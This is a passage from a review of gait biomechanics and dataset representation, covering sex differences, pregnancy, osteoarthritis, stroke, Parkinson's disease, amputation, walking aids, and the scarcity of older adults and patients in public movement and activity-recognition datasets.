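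Bruening, Baird and colleagues (2020), in *Whole body kinematic sex differences persist across non-dimensional gait speeds*, controlled for both. They recorded 24 male and 24 female students in identical shoes on a treadmill, at three walking and three running speeds matched to each person's leg length. The women's legs were 9% shorter, so they walked at about 1.4 metres a second when the men walked at 1.5. The three walking speeds correspond to Froude numbers of about 0.10, 0.23 and 0.41. (Bruening and colleagues themselves give the square root of these, v/√(gL), which some researchers also call the Froude number.)

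The women took shorter steps than the men, but not relative to leg length. Cadence did not differ significantly before or after scaling, and neither did the scaled vertical and sideways movement of the centre of mass. However, the women's pelvises tilted more from side to side and turned more about the vertical axis, their trunks turned more, and their ankles moved through a larger range, mainly because they pointed their feet further down at push-off. Sideways trunk movement did not clearly differ, although earlier studies of how people recognise a walker's sex had identified it as typical of men.

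Across all six speeds, sex accounted for 57% of the variation between people in trunk rotation, 44% in the side-to-side tilt of the pelvis and 22% in ankle range. Trunk rotation differed mostly in running, and at the fastest speed women rotated their trunks nearly twice as much as men. A worn sensor can also detect some of these differences. In *Differences between Sexes and Speed Levels in Pelvic 3D Kinematic Patterns*, women's pelvises rotated more than men's at every running speed, while cadence did not differ.

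Bruening and colleagues expected learned habits to matter less as the task became harder, so that men and women would move more alike at high speed. Instead, the differences persisted or grew, which they interpret as a sign that anatomy is mainly responsible. That is plausible, but a lifelong habit could also persist through a few minutes of fast running. The men also had a higher BMI than the women (25.3, compared with 21.1), and all the participants were healthy students.

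Adjusting for body size and walking speed can remove a sex difference in one measure of posture but not in a closely related one. *Kinematic aspects of trunk motion and gender effect in normal adults* found that women held their trunks about 5° more upright than men. After adjustment for BMI and scaled walking speed, the difference remained when the researchers measured the trunk relative to the room but disappeared when they measured it relative to the pelvis.

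Men and women can differ reliably on average and still mostly overlap. Among the 200 adults in *Influence of age and gender on gait kinematics of pelvis and hip*, the men averaged 109 steps a minute (standard deviation 12.5) and the women 115 (standard deviation 9.9). If both follow a bell curve, about a third of the men take more steps a minute than the average woman, and guessing a walker's sex from cadence alone would be right about 61% of the time. The overlap may be even greater, because the paper's breakdown by age implies that the women averaged only about 110.

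A training set of only men would therefore include many walks at a typical woman's cadence, but might include very few runs with a typical woman's trunk rotation.

### How pregnancy changes the body

When researchers compare heavy people with light people, or men with women, the groups also differ in many other ways. Pregnancy changes a woman's body within months but leaves her sex and leg length the same and her lifelong habits mostly unchanged. Researchers who follow the same woman throughout pregnancy can therefore be more confident that a change in her walk comes from the change in her body.

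*Pregnancy-induced gait alterations* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists the participants of 21 studies, including 18 Czech women whose average BMI rose from 22.8 at 14 weeks of pregnancy to 25.5 at 28 weeks and 27.2 at 37 weeks. For a woman 1.65 metres tall, that is a gain of about 12 kilograms. By 28 weeks after birth, the average was back to 22.5. Pregnancy changes body shape mostly in the lower trunk, which moves the centre of mass forward. Li and colleagues say that it also moves down, but Catena and colleagues measured it moving up.

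Hormones, including relaxin and progesterone, loosen the ligaments during pregnancy. This may affect how women walk, but the effect is hard to separate from that of the weight gain, which happens at the same time. Several studies also found that the arches of the feet flatten as pregnancy progresses and more of the sole touches the ground.

*What do we actually know about the biomechanics of pregnancy and labour?* (Topalidou, Haworth and colleagues, 2025) found contradictory evidence on whether the lower back arches more during pregnancy to balance the abdomen, as many people expect. Pauk and Swinarska measured an increase in the lumbar curve from 40.0° to 44.2° between the second and third trimesters, and Schröder and colleagues a decrease from 51.1° to 49.4°. Moore and colleagues found that the curve flattened in 56% of their participants between the first and second trimesters, while 44%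 had a deeper curve by the third. Bivia-Roig and colleagues found no significant difference between pregnant women, women who had recently given birth and women who had never given birth.

Small samples probably explain some of these conflicts. Topalidou and colleagues reviewed 87 studies. Half had 23 or fewer participants, and only one explicitly reported ethnicity. The review found wide variation between women and no consistent biomechanical pattern across pregnancy.

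### Walking while pregnant

Gait changes little in the first trimester, which ends at about 13 weeks. Differences usually appear in the second trimester and grow in the third, which starts at about 28 weeks. Li and colleagues pooled results from 598 women who walked at their own pace. They report each effect in standard deviations, along with the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain.

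| Measure | Change in pregnancy | Variation between studies beyond chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step width | +0.45 | 19% |
| Walking speed | −0.55 | 77% |
| Double support time | +0.41 | 87% |
| Gait cycle time | +0.38 | 54% |
| Stride length | −0.29 | 81% |

An effect of 0.45 means the average pregnant woman takes wider steps than about two thirds of the women in the comparison groups. The studies also agree most closely on step width, which increased steadily with each week of pregnancy. Stride length fell with each week, but this trend was no longer statistically significant when Li and colleagues included only women who walked barefoot. Speed and double support showed no steady weekly trend. They may change abruptly at certain stages, or depend more on pain and caution than on the week of pregnancy.

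*Trunk motion and gait characteristics of pregnant women when walking* (Gilleard, 2013) followed nine women through pregnancy and retested 12 non-pregnant women over a similar period. The non-pregnant women's results show how much a measurement typically varies between sessions without pregnancy.

| Measure | 24 weeks | 38 weeks | 8 weeks after birth | Typical retest error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
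| Step width | 19.6 cm | 20.8 cm | 19.1 cm | 1.15 cm |
| Stride length | 141.1 cm | 138.1 cm | 139.5 cm | 2.0 cm |
| Rotation of the pelvis | 16.8° | 13.9° | 14.3° | 2.3° |
| Rotation between pelvis and chest | 22.0° | 17.3° | 20.5° | 2.9° |

The steps widened by 1.2 centimetres, barely more than the retest error. The trend may well be real, since an average over nine women varies less than a single measurement, but it would be hard to detect in any one of them. Walking speed stayed at about 1.3 metres a second throughout. Other studies have found larger changes in step width, including Lymbery and Gilleard's average of 2.5 centimetres by late pregnancy.

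Researchers still disagree about whether pregnant women waddle. Gilleard argues that wider steps carry the body further to each side, which would produce a waddle. Foti, Davids and Bagley (2000), in *A biomechanical analysis of gait during pregnancy*, recorded 15 women late in the third trimester and again a year after birth. They found no evidence of a waddle and described the women's movement as remarkably unchanged. The pelvis tilted forward 4° more on average during pregnancy, but individual changes ranged from an increase of 13° to a decrease of 10°. According to Li and colleagues, the study excluded women whose body fat hid the landmarks used to place the markers, so it may have missed some of those whose walk changed most.

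Li and colleagues cite a study by Christensen and colleagues in which the gait cycle was 4% longer in pregnant women than in non-pregnant women, and 9% longer in those with pelvic pain. Many studies exclude women with such pain, which probably makes the average effect of pregnancy look smaller than it is.

### Joint loads in pregnancy

Foti and colleagues found that the loads on the hip and ankle increased even though the women moved in much the same way. They concluded that the muscles were working harder to keep the gait normal. Yet *Biomechanics of Gait during Pregnancy*, a review of nine follow-up studies, lists the same experiment among those in which the ankle moment fell. The review uses figures divided by body weight, so the ankle moment probably rose by less than the women's weight did.

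Other results in that review suggest that the hip takes on more of the work. One follow-up study found a higher moment per kilogram in the hip extensors and a lower one in the knee extensors. Topalidou and colleagues also describe lower ankle power and greater demand on the hip in late pregnancy. Older adults show a similar shift from ankle to hip, but these women are mostly in their twenties and thirties, so a model that had learned to associate the shift with old age could misread it.

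Paul and colleagues calculated that hip moments in standing work postures were 2.8 times as high at 40 weeks of pregnancy as at 10 weeks, and attributed about half of the increase to changes in posture. Some studies found that pregnant women take longer to stand up from a chair and spend more time in double support when going down stairs.

### After birth

Steps become narrower again quite soon after birth. Gilleard's participants had returned to their earlier step width by eight weeks, but their pelvic rotation had not significantly recovered. Topalidou and colleagues cite three longitudinal studies in which changes in step timing and length generally reversed after birth. They also cite work in which women still stood up from a chair differently after delivery.

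Eight of the 21 studies that Li and colleagues pooled used women who had given birth as the comparison group, some of them only weeks after the birth. If their gait had not fully recovered, these studies underestimate how much pregnancy changes it. Recording women before they conceive would avoid this problem, but researchers rarely can.

### Pregnancy as a test of a model

For most groups, a subject-wise split is the strict test of a model, but pregnancy can make a model fail even on a person in its training set. If a woman calibrates a device at 12 weeks, her weight, step width and joint moments may all have changed by 38 weeks. Her growing abdomen can also tilt a device worn on a waistband, which may contribute to errors in step counts. Video models face a different problem because they have to fit a body surface to a shape that few of their training examples share.

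To measure how much worse a model performs as pregnancy progresses, researchers could train it on recordings from early pregnancy and test it on the same women in each later trimester and after birth. They would also need to retest a control group of women who are not pregnant, like Gilleard's, at the same intervals. Koffman and colleagues' wrist data showed that recordings of one person differ between days, so the control group would show how much of the model's decline comes from the passage of time alone.

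## Laboratory comparisons of movement after injury or with disease

Injury and disease change how people move, partly through the damage itself and partly through how people work around it. When a joint hurts, a muscle is weak or the brain controls a limb poorly, other joints and the other leg take over some of the work, which clinicians call compensation. People can usually compensate in more than one way, so two people with the same diagnosis can move differently.

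### How people compensate

Healthy people bend the hip, knee and ankle to keep the swinging foot from catching the ground as they walk. In *Impact of amputation level and vaulting on loading parameters*, Pröbsting, Schmalz and Bellmann (2025) describe how people who can't bend one of these joints enough compensate by hiking up the hip on the affected side, swinging the leg outwards in an arc (circumduction), or rising onto the toes of the other foot (vaulting). A sensor on the pelvis would register hip hiking as a sideways tilt and vaulting as an extra rise, while circumduction would be clearest at the foot.

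People with a painful hip often lean the trunk over it when they walk. While one leg bears the weight, the force from the ground passes to the inner side of the hip and creates a turning force (the hip adduction moment) that tends to drop the pelvis on the other side. Leaning over the painful hip brings the force closer to the joint, which reduces the moment.

### Osteoarthritis of the knee and hip

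Osteoarthritis is a gradual breakdown of a joint's cartilage and the tissue around it. *Analysis of knee flexion characteristics and how they alter* (McCarthy, Hodgins and colleagues, 2013) compared 23 people with knee osteoarthritis to 21 matched healthy people. The patients' knees moved through 10.3° while the foot was on the ground, compared with 18.0° in the healthy group, and through 54.8° while it was in the air, compared with 61.2°. Their strides took 1.12 seconds, compared with 1.06. According to *The PICO project*, people with knee pain and weak muscles seem to avoid using the muscles at the front of the thigh, and they keep up their speed by moving the hip more. Older adults also shift work to the hip.

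The evidence on knee load is less consistent. Researchers often measure the knee adduction moment, which pushes the knee towards a bow-legged position and loads its inner side. A review, *Association of malalignment, muscular dysfunction, proprioception, laxity and abnormal joint loading*, found that people with osteoarthritis on the inner side of the knee were more likely to have a high moment, though most of its evidence was of low quality. Hálfdanardóttir, Ramsey and Briem (2018), in *Timing of Frontal Plane Trunk Lean, Not Magnitude, Mediates Frontal Plane Knee*, found no difference in the peak moment between 17 men with moderate osteoarthritis and 14 without it. However, the patients spent longer with both feet on the ground and leaned their trunks towards the supporting leg later.

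*Medial meniscus extrusion during gait identifies altered knee mechanical loading* shows how the choice of comparison group affects the result. The first peak of the moment averaged 0.47 newton-metres per kilogram in people with early osteoarthritis, 0.46 in older people without it and 0.54 in young people, who also walked faster. Comparing the patients only with the young people would have suggested that the disease reduces the load.

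*Effects of Walking With a Cane on Frontal Plane Hip Joint Loading* (Tazawa, Arii and colleagues, 2022) measured 27 people awaiting surgery to replace one hip joint. The patients walked at only 0.67 metres a second.

| Measure | Painful side | Other side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time on the ground per step (median) | 0.87 s | 0.99 s |
| Trunk lean towards that side | 5.9° (SD 4.0°) | 1.6° (SD 3.0°) |
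| Furthest backward reach of the thigh | −1.3° (SD 11.5°) | 5.2° (SD 12.2°) |
| Peak hip adduction moment | 0.76 Nm/kg (SD 0.17) | 0.87 Nm/kg (SD 0.19) |

SD is the standard deviation between patients. Even the shape of the force curve varied between patients. In healthy walking, the vertical force under the foot has two peaks per step, but some of these patients had one peak and others had more than two. The "peak" therefore came early in the step for some people and in the middle for others.

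### Reconstruction of a knee ligament

The anterior cruciate ligament stops the shin bone from sliding forward under the thigh bone. Surgeons often replace a torn one with a graft. Esmaeili, Jafarnezhadgero and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Dependent Alterations in Walking Biomechanics After Anterior Cruciate Ligament Reconstruction*, pooled 31 studies that compared 1,024 patients with 701 healthy people. The patients' knees bent about 2° less while the foot was on the ground, a difference of 0.50 standard deviations. If the angles follow a bell curve, the average patient bends the knee less than about 69% of healthy people do. The force of the ground on the foot also creates a moment that tends to bend the knee. This moment was 0.57 standard deviations lower in the patients, and 1.13 lower in studies done within a year of surgery.

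Sajedi, Aydın and colleagues (2025), in *Gait Biomechanical Differences in the Anterior Cruciate Ligament Reconstructed and Contralateral Limb*, compared the repaired knee with the patient's other knee instead. The repaired knee bent less, by 1.14 standard deviations in the first six months and 0.52 in the next six. After a year the difference was 0.10, which could easily be chance, but Esmaeili and colleagues still found a difference of 0.49 from healthy people at that stage. The two legs may therefore become alike without returning to normal, perhaps because the uninjured leg changes too. This is tentative because most of the evidence compares different patients at each stage. If it is right, a model that detects old injuries by comparing a person's two legs could miss some of them.

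Neither review pooled results on step timing. *A conceptual framework for a sports knee injury performance profile (SKIPP)* cites work in which the strength of the front thigh muscles explained more than a quarter of the variation between patients in peak knee bend.

### Stroke

A stroke often weakens one side of the body. Kettlety, Finley and colleagues (2023), in *Speed-dependent biomechanical changes vary across individual gait metrics post-stroke*, compared 28 people at least six months after a stroke with 26 healthy older adults, all walking on treadmills at several speeds. After allowing for speed, they found that the patients bent the knee of the weaker leg 17° less in the swing phase, hiked the hip 6° more and swung the foot 2 centimetres further out. The patients' step lengths and step timing were also more uneven. When they walked faster, their step lengths became more even, but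 the timing of double support became less even.

The study did not measure joint moments. *Changes in Lower Limb Muscle Activation and Degree of Weight Support* gives a different indication of how load shifts, citing a finding that stroke patients put about 61 to 81% of their weight on the stronger leg.

Kettlety and colleagues also used an algorithm to group people by seven gait measures, without labels showing who had had a stroke. At the patients' preferred speeds, one group contained all 47 healthy adults (some of them young) and 11 of the 28 patients. The other contained the remaining 17 patients, who had more severe leg impairment.

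Patients who clearly walk abnormally also differ from each other. *Gait Patterns in Hemiplegic Patients with Equinus Foot Deformity* sorted the strides of 49 patients with one-sided paralysis and a downward-pointing foot into five patterns, whose average speeds ranged from 0.19 to 0.71 metres a second. Age, body mass index and time since the stroke did not differ significantly between the patterns, so the participant details that a dataset usually records might not show which patterns it contains.

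### Parkinson's disease

In Parkinson's disease, the loss of dopamine-producing brain cells makes movement slow and stiff. *Gait parameters of Parkinson's disease compared with healthy controls* (Zanardi, da Silva and colleagues, 2021) pooled 72 studies with 3,027 participants. On average, patients walked 0.17 metres a second slower than healthy people, took strides 16 centimetres shorter and spent 1.8 percentage points more of the gait cycle in double support, with both feet on the ground. Their cadence was about two steps a minute higher. But *Gait analysis in the early stage of Parkinson's disease* found a lower cadence in 63 patients, who took 106 to 112 steps a minute compared with 129 in healthy people.

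Joints also move less in people with Parkinson's disease. In *An artificial neural network approach to detect presence and severity of Parkinson's*, the hip moved through 33.0° on average in patients and 37.4° in healthy people, and the knee through 52.3° and 60.1°. Hip movement varied more among patients, with a standard deviation of 11.9° compared with 5.2° in healthy people. If the patients' values follow a bell curve, over a third of patients moved the hip more than the average healthy person. *Biomechanics Parameters of Gait Analysis to Characterize Parkinson's Disease* reports less evidence on joint moments.

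Some patients also have episodes of freezing, in which they try to walk but their feet seem stuck to the floor. An average stride can't represent this, because the walking stops. In *Measurement of Step Angle for Quantifying the Gait Impairment of Parkinson's Disease*, patients took an average of 51 steps to complete a task, with a standard deviation of 59. Healthy people took an average of 31 steps, with a standard deviation of 9. Since step counts can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average means that a few patients took far more steps than the others.

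### Lower-limb amputation

Fontes, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *Alterations in Spatiotemporal Parameters in Patients With Lower‐Limb Amputation*, pooled 12 studies of people who had lost one leg above or below the knee. These patients walked 0.24 metres a second slower than able-bodied people, took six fewer steps a minute, and had strides 12 centimetres shorter and steps 5 centimetres wider.

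Pröbsting and colleagues, whose study comes from the prosthesis maker Ottobock, compared three levels of amputation in 82 people.

| Measure | Below the knee (44 people) | Above the knee (30) | At the hip (8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking speed | 1.31 m/s | 1.26 m/s | 1.13 m/s |
| Extra stance time on the sound leg | 2.7% of the cycle | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Peak knee extension moment, sound leg | 0.51 Nm/kg (SD 0.19) | 0.60 (SD 0.29) | 0.76 (SD 0.20) |
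| People who vault | 12% | 63% | 100% |

The differences in stance time are statistically significant, but those in speed and knee moment are not. People with an above-knee amputation took a longer step with the prosthesis than with the sound leg, by an average of 4 centimetres with a standard deviation of 6. If these differences were normally distributed, about a quarter of the people would have taken a longer step with the sound leg.

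Joint angles are more consistent. *Walking asymmetry and its relation to patient-reported and performance-based outcome measures* cites work in which more than 80% of people with limb loss had recurring differences between the legs, such as less hip extension on the prosthetic side late in stance. *Effects of a Powered Ankle-Foot Prosthesis and Physical Therapy on Function* describes extra hip power on the prosthetic side after above-knee amputation, thought to replace the power the ankle would have supplied.

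### Canes and walkers

A walking aid further changes how a person moves. Tazawa and colleagues had their hip patients hold a cane in the hand opposite the painful hip. Pushing down on it took some weight off the leg and helped hold the pelvis level. The peak force under the foot fell by 10% and the peak hip adduction moment by 25%. Trunk lean fell from 5.9° to 4.8°. Cadence dropped from 94 to 86 steps a minute, but strides lengthened, so speed hardly changed. A study cited in *Effect of the Carbon-Curved Cane Use on Gait in Chronic Stroke–Induced Hemiplegia* found that a cane can make people walk faster and reduce circumduction after a stroke.

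A rollator, or wheeled walker, affects posture more than canes do. Ito, Igawa and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Walking Aids on Knee Adduction Moment After Total Knee Arthroplasty*, tested eight women who had had a knee replaced. Early in stance on the operated leg, their trunks tilted forward 0.6° without an aid, 4.3° with two canes, 8.5° with a rollator and 21.0° with a rollator that supported the forearms. At a tilt of 21°, the forward axis of an accelerometer fixed to the trunk picks up about 36% of gravity (the sine of 21°), compared with 1% at 0.6°. A model trained on people walking upright could misclassify this signal as leaning forward or bending down.

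The women's arms also carried some of their weight. With the forearm rollator, the peak force under the operated leg early in stance fell from 0.95 to 0.78 times body weight. A model that puts all of a person's weight on the feet would overestimate the load on the legs.

Arm swing changes too. In *StraightenUp+*, Cajamarca, Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) observed residents of a care home in Chile, more than half of whom used a mobility device. They noticed that the wrists of people using these devices often stayed still, so a wrist sensor doesn't record the regular swing that marks walking. A cane moves with each stride, but its tip hits the ground, which probably adds a jolt to the signal from that wrist. Many residents also used a cane, walker or handrail to stand up, which may change the signal from that movement as well.

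Walking aids differ in their effect on step timing. A review by Mundt, Batista and colleagues (2019), *Walking with rollator*, cites a study of seven people in which stance took up about 58% of the gait cycle with a rollator and 68% with crutches or a frame without wheels, which users have to move forward before each step. Regular users walked faster and took longer strides with a rollator than without one, while results for first-time users were mixed. Lending rollators to healthy volunteers is therefore a doubtful way to collect training data. *Biomechanical analysis of rollator walking* (Alkjær, Larsen and colleagues, 2006) tested seven healthy women and found that using a rollator halved the moment straightening the knee and increased the work done by the hip muscles, but these women had no weakness or pain to relieve.

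### Slow walking and missing patients

Most of these patients walk slowly, which changes anyone's gait. Kettlety and colleagues found that healthy adults' peak knee bend in the swing phase rose by about 12° for each extra metre per second, so a healthy person who slowed from 1.3 to 0.7 metres a second would lose about 7°. The 17° difference after stroke is in addition to any such effect, because the analysis adjusted for speed. The 6.4° difference that McCarthy and colleagues found in knee osteoarthritis may be partly due to speed. A healthy person would have to slow by about half a metre a second to lose that much from slowing alone, which seems too much for patients whose strides took only 6% longer.

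Walking speed may also explain why studies of hip osteoarthritis disagree. *Comparison of Gait Symmetry and Joint Moments* found no difference in the hip adduction moment between patients and healthy people. It notes that an earlier study with the opposite result tested patients who walked at only about 0.65 metres a second. As with ageing, though, correcting for speed could remove part of the disease's real effect.

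The problem is hard to resolve from published work on ligament reconstruction because only 19 of the 32 studies that Sajedi and colleagues reviewed reported walking speed.

The most impaired people are often missing from these studies. Kettlety and colleagues left out anyone whose slowest speed was below 0.20 metres a second. Zanardi and colleagues excluded studies of people with freezing and included only patients tested while their medication was working. Tazawa and colleagues enrolled 60 people but analysed only 27, all of whom could walk without a cane. *CLINICAL ASSESSMENTS AND GAIT CHARACTERISTICS BY SUBTYPE CLASSIFICATION* (Hosoi, Kamimoto and colleagues, 2025) studied 59 stroke patients, some of whom normally used an aid, but all had to walk without one during the test.

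Patients who take part provide less data than healthy volunteers. In *Towards Data-Driven Adaptive Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-stroke Gait*, Weigend, Choe and colleagues (2025) recorded an average of 334 strides from each stroke survivor and 2,118 from each healthy volunteer, partly because the survivors tired quickly. In *Individual Variability in Deep Learning-Based Joint Angle Estimation from a Single IMU*, Toyoshima, Lee and colleagues (2025) had healthy people walk at three speeds but asked people awaiting hip replacement to walk at only one. A model trained on such data would learn little about how patients' movement changes with speed. Many of the patients could manage only three or four round trips of an 18-metre path, while others walked much like healthy people.

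### Why patients are not one target group

For some measures, patients differ more from each other than their average differs from that of healthy people.

| Condition and measure | Difference between averages | SD among patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knee osteoarthritis: knee movement in stance (McCarthy and colleagues) | 7.7° | 4.0° |
| Ligament reconstruction: peak knee bend (Esmaeili and colleagues) | 2.0° | About 4° |
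| Parkinson's disease: hip movement (*An artificial neural network approach*) | 4.4° | 11.9° |
| Parkinson's disease: steps to complete a task (*Measurement of Step Angle*) | 20 | 59 |

The 4° figure for ligament reconstruction is a rough estimate from the pooled results. Knee movement in osteoarthritis is the exception in the table because, if the patients' values follow a bell curve, nearly all of them fall below the healthy average.

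This spread makes a single generalisation gap for "patients" hard to interpret. Suppose a model trained on healthy people works equally well for the 11 stroke patients who walked like healthy people, but its F1 score is 0.20 lower for the other 17. The average gap would be 0.12, which is wrong for both groups, and it would change if the researchers recruited more people with mild symptoms. Similarly, adding recordings of patients who hike the hip to the training data may not help a model with patients who vault. Results would be easier to interpret if they were broken down by walking speed, type of aid and severity as well as by diagnosis.

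## Surveys of who is in the datasets

A model can learn how a frail 85-year-old or a stroke patient walks only if its training data include such people. Many researchers who build models use public datasets instead of recording people themselves, so the choice of volunteers for a few dozen datasets affects many models.

In *Human Locomotion Databases*, Pinto-Fernandez, Rodriguez-Cianca and colleagues (2024) found 93 public datasets of walking and other locomotion. The datasets cover flat and sloped walking well but many other everyday movements poorly, and most have few participants. Their formats also differ, which makes the data harder to pool. Yu and colleagues, citing this review, add that the datasets lack detailed information about their participants. Without the participants' ages, it is impossible to tell whether a model trained on the data could have learned how old people move.

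### Older adults in motion-capture datasets

Yu and colleagues looked specifically for older adults in human-motion datasets. They searched the Web of Science, an index of research papers, for work on such datasets published from 2021 to 2025. They kept public datasets that used cameras and markers to record common kinds of locomotion, and when a dataset combined several earlier ones, they counted the originals. Of the resulting 41 datasets, 19 are clinical and come from laboratory studies of how particular groups move. The other 22 are general-purpose, mainly for uses such as animation, video games and simulation, and their performers are typically campus volunteers or professional actors.

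The researchers could identify older adults in only eight datasets, all of them clinical.

| What participants did | Body parts recorded | Older adults | All participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walked at their preferred speed | Full body | 40 | 138 |
| Stood still | Full body | 22 | 49 |
| Walked at three speeds of their choice | Legs | 20 | 30 |
| Walked on the floor and a treadmill at various speeds | Legs | 18 | 42 |
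| Walked for 60 seconds | Legs | 14 | 14 |
| Walked normally and while being disturbed | Full body | 3 | 50 |
| Walked on the level, on ramps and on stairs | Full body | 3 | 50 |
| Walked | Legs | 1 | 2 |

These 121 older adults make up either 31% or 12% of the participants, depending on the denominator. The paper first sets them against 385 people, evidently the participants in the eight datasets that include anyone old. But all 41 datasets together have more than 995 participants, and 12% is the better guide to what a model would learn from if someone trained it on everything. (The paper's totals don't quite match its own list of datasets. The list adds up to 375 people rather than 385, and to 68 older adults with full-body recordings rather than the 75 in the text.)

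The true share could be higher than 12%, because 11 of the 22 general-purpose datasets don't give their participants' ages. One of these is Carnegie Mellon University's CMU MoCap, which has 109 participants. The other 11 do give ages, and none includes an older adult. Fourteen of the 22 datasets have eight participants or fewer, and six of those have only one.

Yu and colleagues describe the full-body recordings of older adults as limited to walking and standing. The one exception in their list is the dataset with ramps and stairs, where only three of the 50 participants are older. Young volunteers in other clinical datasets also ran, jumped, squatted and got up from chairs. Yu and colleagues suggest that frailty may explain why older people are missing from the harder tasks, since squat jumps and fast running could be too demanding. Frailty is a weaker explanation for the lack of recordings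 of older people getting up from chairs, because most of them do so several times a day. Four of the eight datasets recorded only the legs, so they don't show how older people use their arms to balance.

### Young actors walking "old"

Some datasets substitute acted motion for older participants. Acted motion is movement that someone performs on instruction to imitate something. Four of the general-purpose datasets include walking in an "old" style: CMU MoCap, BFA, 100style and a dataset by Xia and colleagues, whose eight styles also include "proud" and "strutting". Together, the four datasets contain about 12 minutes of forward walking in the "old" style.

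To test the imitations, Yu and colleagues compared them with normal walking from the same datasets and checked whether each difference went in the direction that clinical studies have found in real older adults. Many gait measures were unusable because the clips were too short, the walking paths differed or the feet were modelled too crudely to show when the heel landed. The team could measure speed and the knee's range of motion in all four datasets, cadence in two, and step length and width only in Xia and colleagues' dataset.

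| Dataset | "Old" walking | Average speed | Standard deviation of speed | Knee range, normal to "old" | Steps per minute, normal to "old" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xia and colleagues | 0.75 min | −17% | +38% | 38° to 26° | 106 to 94 |
| CMU MoCap | 2 min | −68% | −63% | 42° to 15° | 109 to 144 |
| BFA | 4.7 min | −32% | −59% | 37° to 21° | Not used |
| 100style | 4.2 min | −67% | −69% | 41° to 33° | Not used |

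As expected, speed and knee range fell in all four datasets. But the actors in two of them slowed down by about two thirds, which looks like caricature. Older adults in the laboratory comparisons walked about 4% slower than young adults in Browne and Franz's study and 30% slower in *Aging in motion*.

Other measures changed in the wrong direction. Cadence rose by about a third in CMU MoCap, although older people usually take fewer steps per minute at a speed they choose. In Xia and colleagues' dataset, steps in the "old" style were 57% as wide as normal, while step length hardly changed. Real older adults more often slow down without a clear change in step width, and those who do change it would be expected to take wider steps, because narrow steps are harder to balance on.

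Yu and colleagues also point out that speed varied much less in "old" walking than in normal walking in three of the datasets, whereas older people's walking tends to be more variable. They conclude that the actors' movements were too controlled. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who walks at a third of the speed has less room to vary it. Dividing each standard deviation by the average speed gives 16% for "old" walking and 14% for normal walking in CMU MoCap, and 30% and 31% in 100style. Relative to the average, speed varied much less in "old" walking only in BFA, at 25% compared with 41%.

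An actor imitating an older person can also exaggerate a real difference in gait. In one CMU MoCap clip, the knees bent about 20° further at their peak than in normal walking, and by different amounts on the two sides. The older participants in Gladfelter and colleagues' study kept their knees only 5 to 7° more bent than younger people did.

These findings rest on very little data. The step-width result comes from 45 seconds of walking. BFA and 100style each have a single performer, and the "old" clips in CMU MoCap come from two. Yu and colleagues compared the actors with published findings about older adults rather than with older adults recorded in the same way. The study is good evidence that these particular clips are poor substitutes for recordings of older people, but it doesn't rule out that a well-instructed actor could do better. Yu and colleagues recommend that anyone recording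 actors decide in advance which features of older people's gait to reproduce, use enough sensors to measure them, and record matching normal walks for comparison.

### Activity-recognition datasets

Datasets for activity recognition have a similar age profile. Fatima (2021), in *Activity Recognition in Older Adults with Training Data from Younger Adults*, gives an age range of 18 to 48 for widely used datasets, citing UCI HAR (smartphone recordings), an early version of WISDM, and Opportunity. None of the three main smartwatch datasets she found represents older adults. The largest, ExtraSensory, has 60 users aged 18 to 42.

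*Recognition of Basic Activities of Daily Living Using Wearable Devices* (Ray, Cherian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average age of participants was 27 or less in each of four common benchmarks: PAMAP2, WISDM, MobiAct and UniMiB-SHAR.

Ray and colleagues also reviewed 58 studies, published from 2019 to 2024, that used worn sensors to recognise basic activities such as eating, washing and getting up. Their search terms included "older" and "elder", so all 58 papers discuss older people in some way, but only eight studies (14%) involved any. Three of the eight examined users' experience of such a system. The other five studied recognition itself, but in two of those most participants were younger and including older adults was not an explicit goal. One of the remaining three tested how well handwashing could be recognised in eight older adults with cognitive impairment. Since the search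 favoured papers that discuss ageing, the share of studies involving older people may well be below 14% in activity recognition as a whole.

An earlier review, *A Systematic Review of Wearable Sensors for Monitoring Physical Activity* (Kristoffersson and Lindén, 2022), covered 54 articles and found gaps in health and sex as well as age. Of the 12 articles on activity recognition, one included patients and one used a dataset with 14 older adults. The articles on fall detection also had few older participants. Even among the nine articles on rehabilitation, only four tested patients, and only five reported participants' sex.

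Information about participants can also get lost when researchers reuse a dataset. Five of the articles used other people's recordings, and at least four of these omitted some of the participants' details. One reported more participants than the original paper did. Another said its dataset included an unknown number of elderly people, although the original paper had reported 14 older adults aged 66 to 86. Readers may therefore have to check the original paper to find out whose data a model learned from, and Kristoffersson and Lindén found that one of the original papers lacked the information too.

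### Exoskeleton studies

An exoskeleton is a wearable frame, usually motorised, that supports or moves the limbs. Its sensors can also measure how the wearer moves. *Use of Lower Limb Exoskeletons as an Assessment Tool* (Moeller, Moehler and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 49 studies that used leg exoskeletons to measure movement. Two studies had no participants, and four didn't describe their participants. The other 43 had 631 participants, of whom 48% were male and 34% female. The studies didn't give the sex of the remaining 18%.

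Patients are better represented in the exoskeleton studies than in most activity-recognition research. About 59% of the participants were healthy, 13% had an incomplete spinal injury and 10% had had a stroke. Another 33 were children with cerebral palsy. By comparison, only 7% of the test participants in Gurchiek and colleagues' review of worn sensors had an impairment. But the exoskeleton studies rarely included older people, even though someone might need an exoskeleton because their strength and balance have declined with age.

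| Average age of participants | Number of studies |
| --- | --- |
| Under 18 | 2 |
| 18 to 40 | 25 |
| 40 to 60 | 3 |
| Over 60 | 2 |
| Only a range given | 3 |
| No age given | 8 |

A dataset can therefore include many patients and still cover a narrow range of ages. It may also include few pregnant or obese participants, but neither Moeller and colleagues nor the reviews of activity recognition and motion capture give totals for these groups, so it isn't possible to calculate even a rough share like the 12% for older adults.

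### A varied dataset with an average age of 27

Readers learn little from a description of a dataset as diverse unless it includes numbers. In *Decoding Psychological States Through Movement*, Lin, Flanigan and Munir (2026) present DUET, a dataset of 12 everyday interactions between two people, such as waving, pointing and hugging. They contrast it with earlier datasets with limited demographic spread, and state that they recruited people with "distinctly different age, height, weight, and cultural backgrounds".

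DUET has 23 participants, 15 male and 8 female. Their ages range from 23 to 42, with an average of 27 and a standard deviation of 4. The group was less varied in age than the range suggests, because with that average and standard deviation, at most one person other than the 42-year-old can have been over 35. The dataset contains no children and nobody over 42, although Lin and colleagues name nursing facilities among the places where it might be useful.

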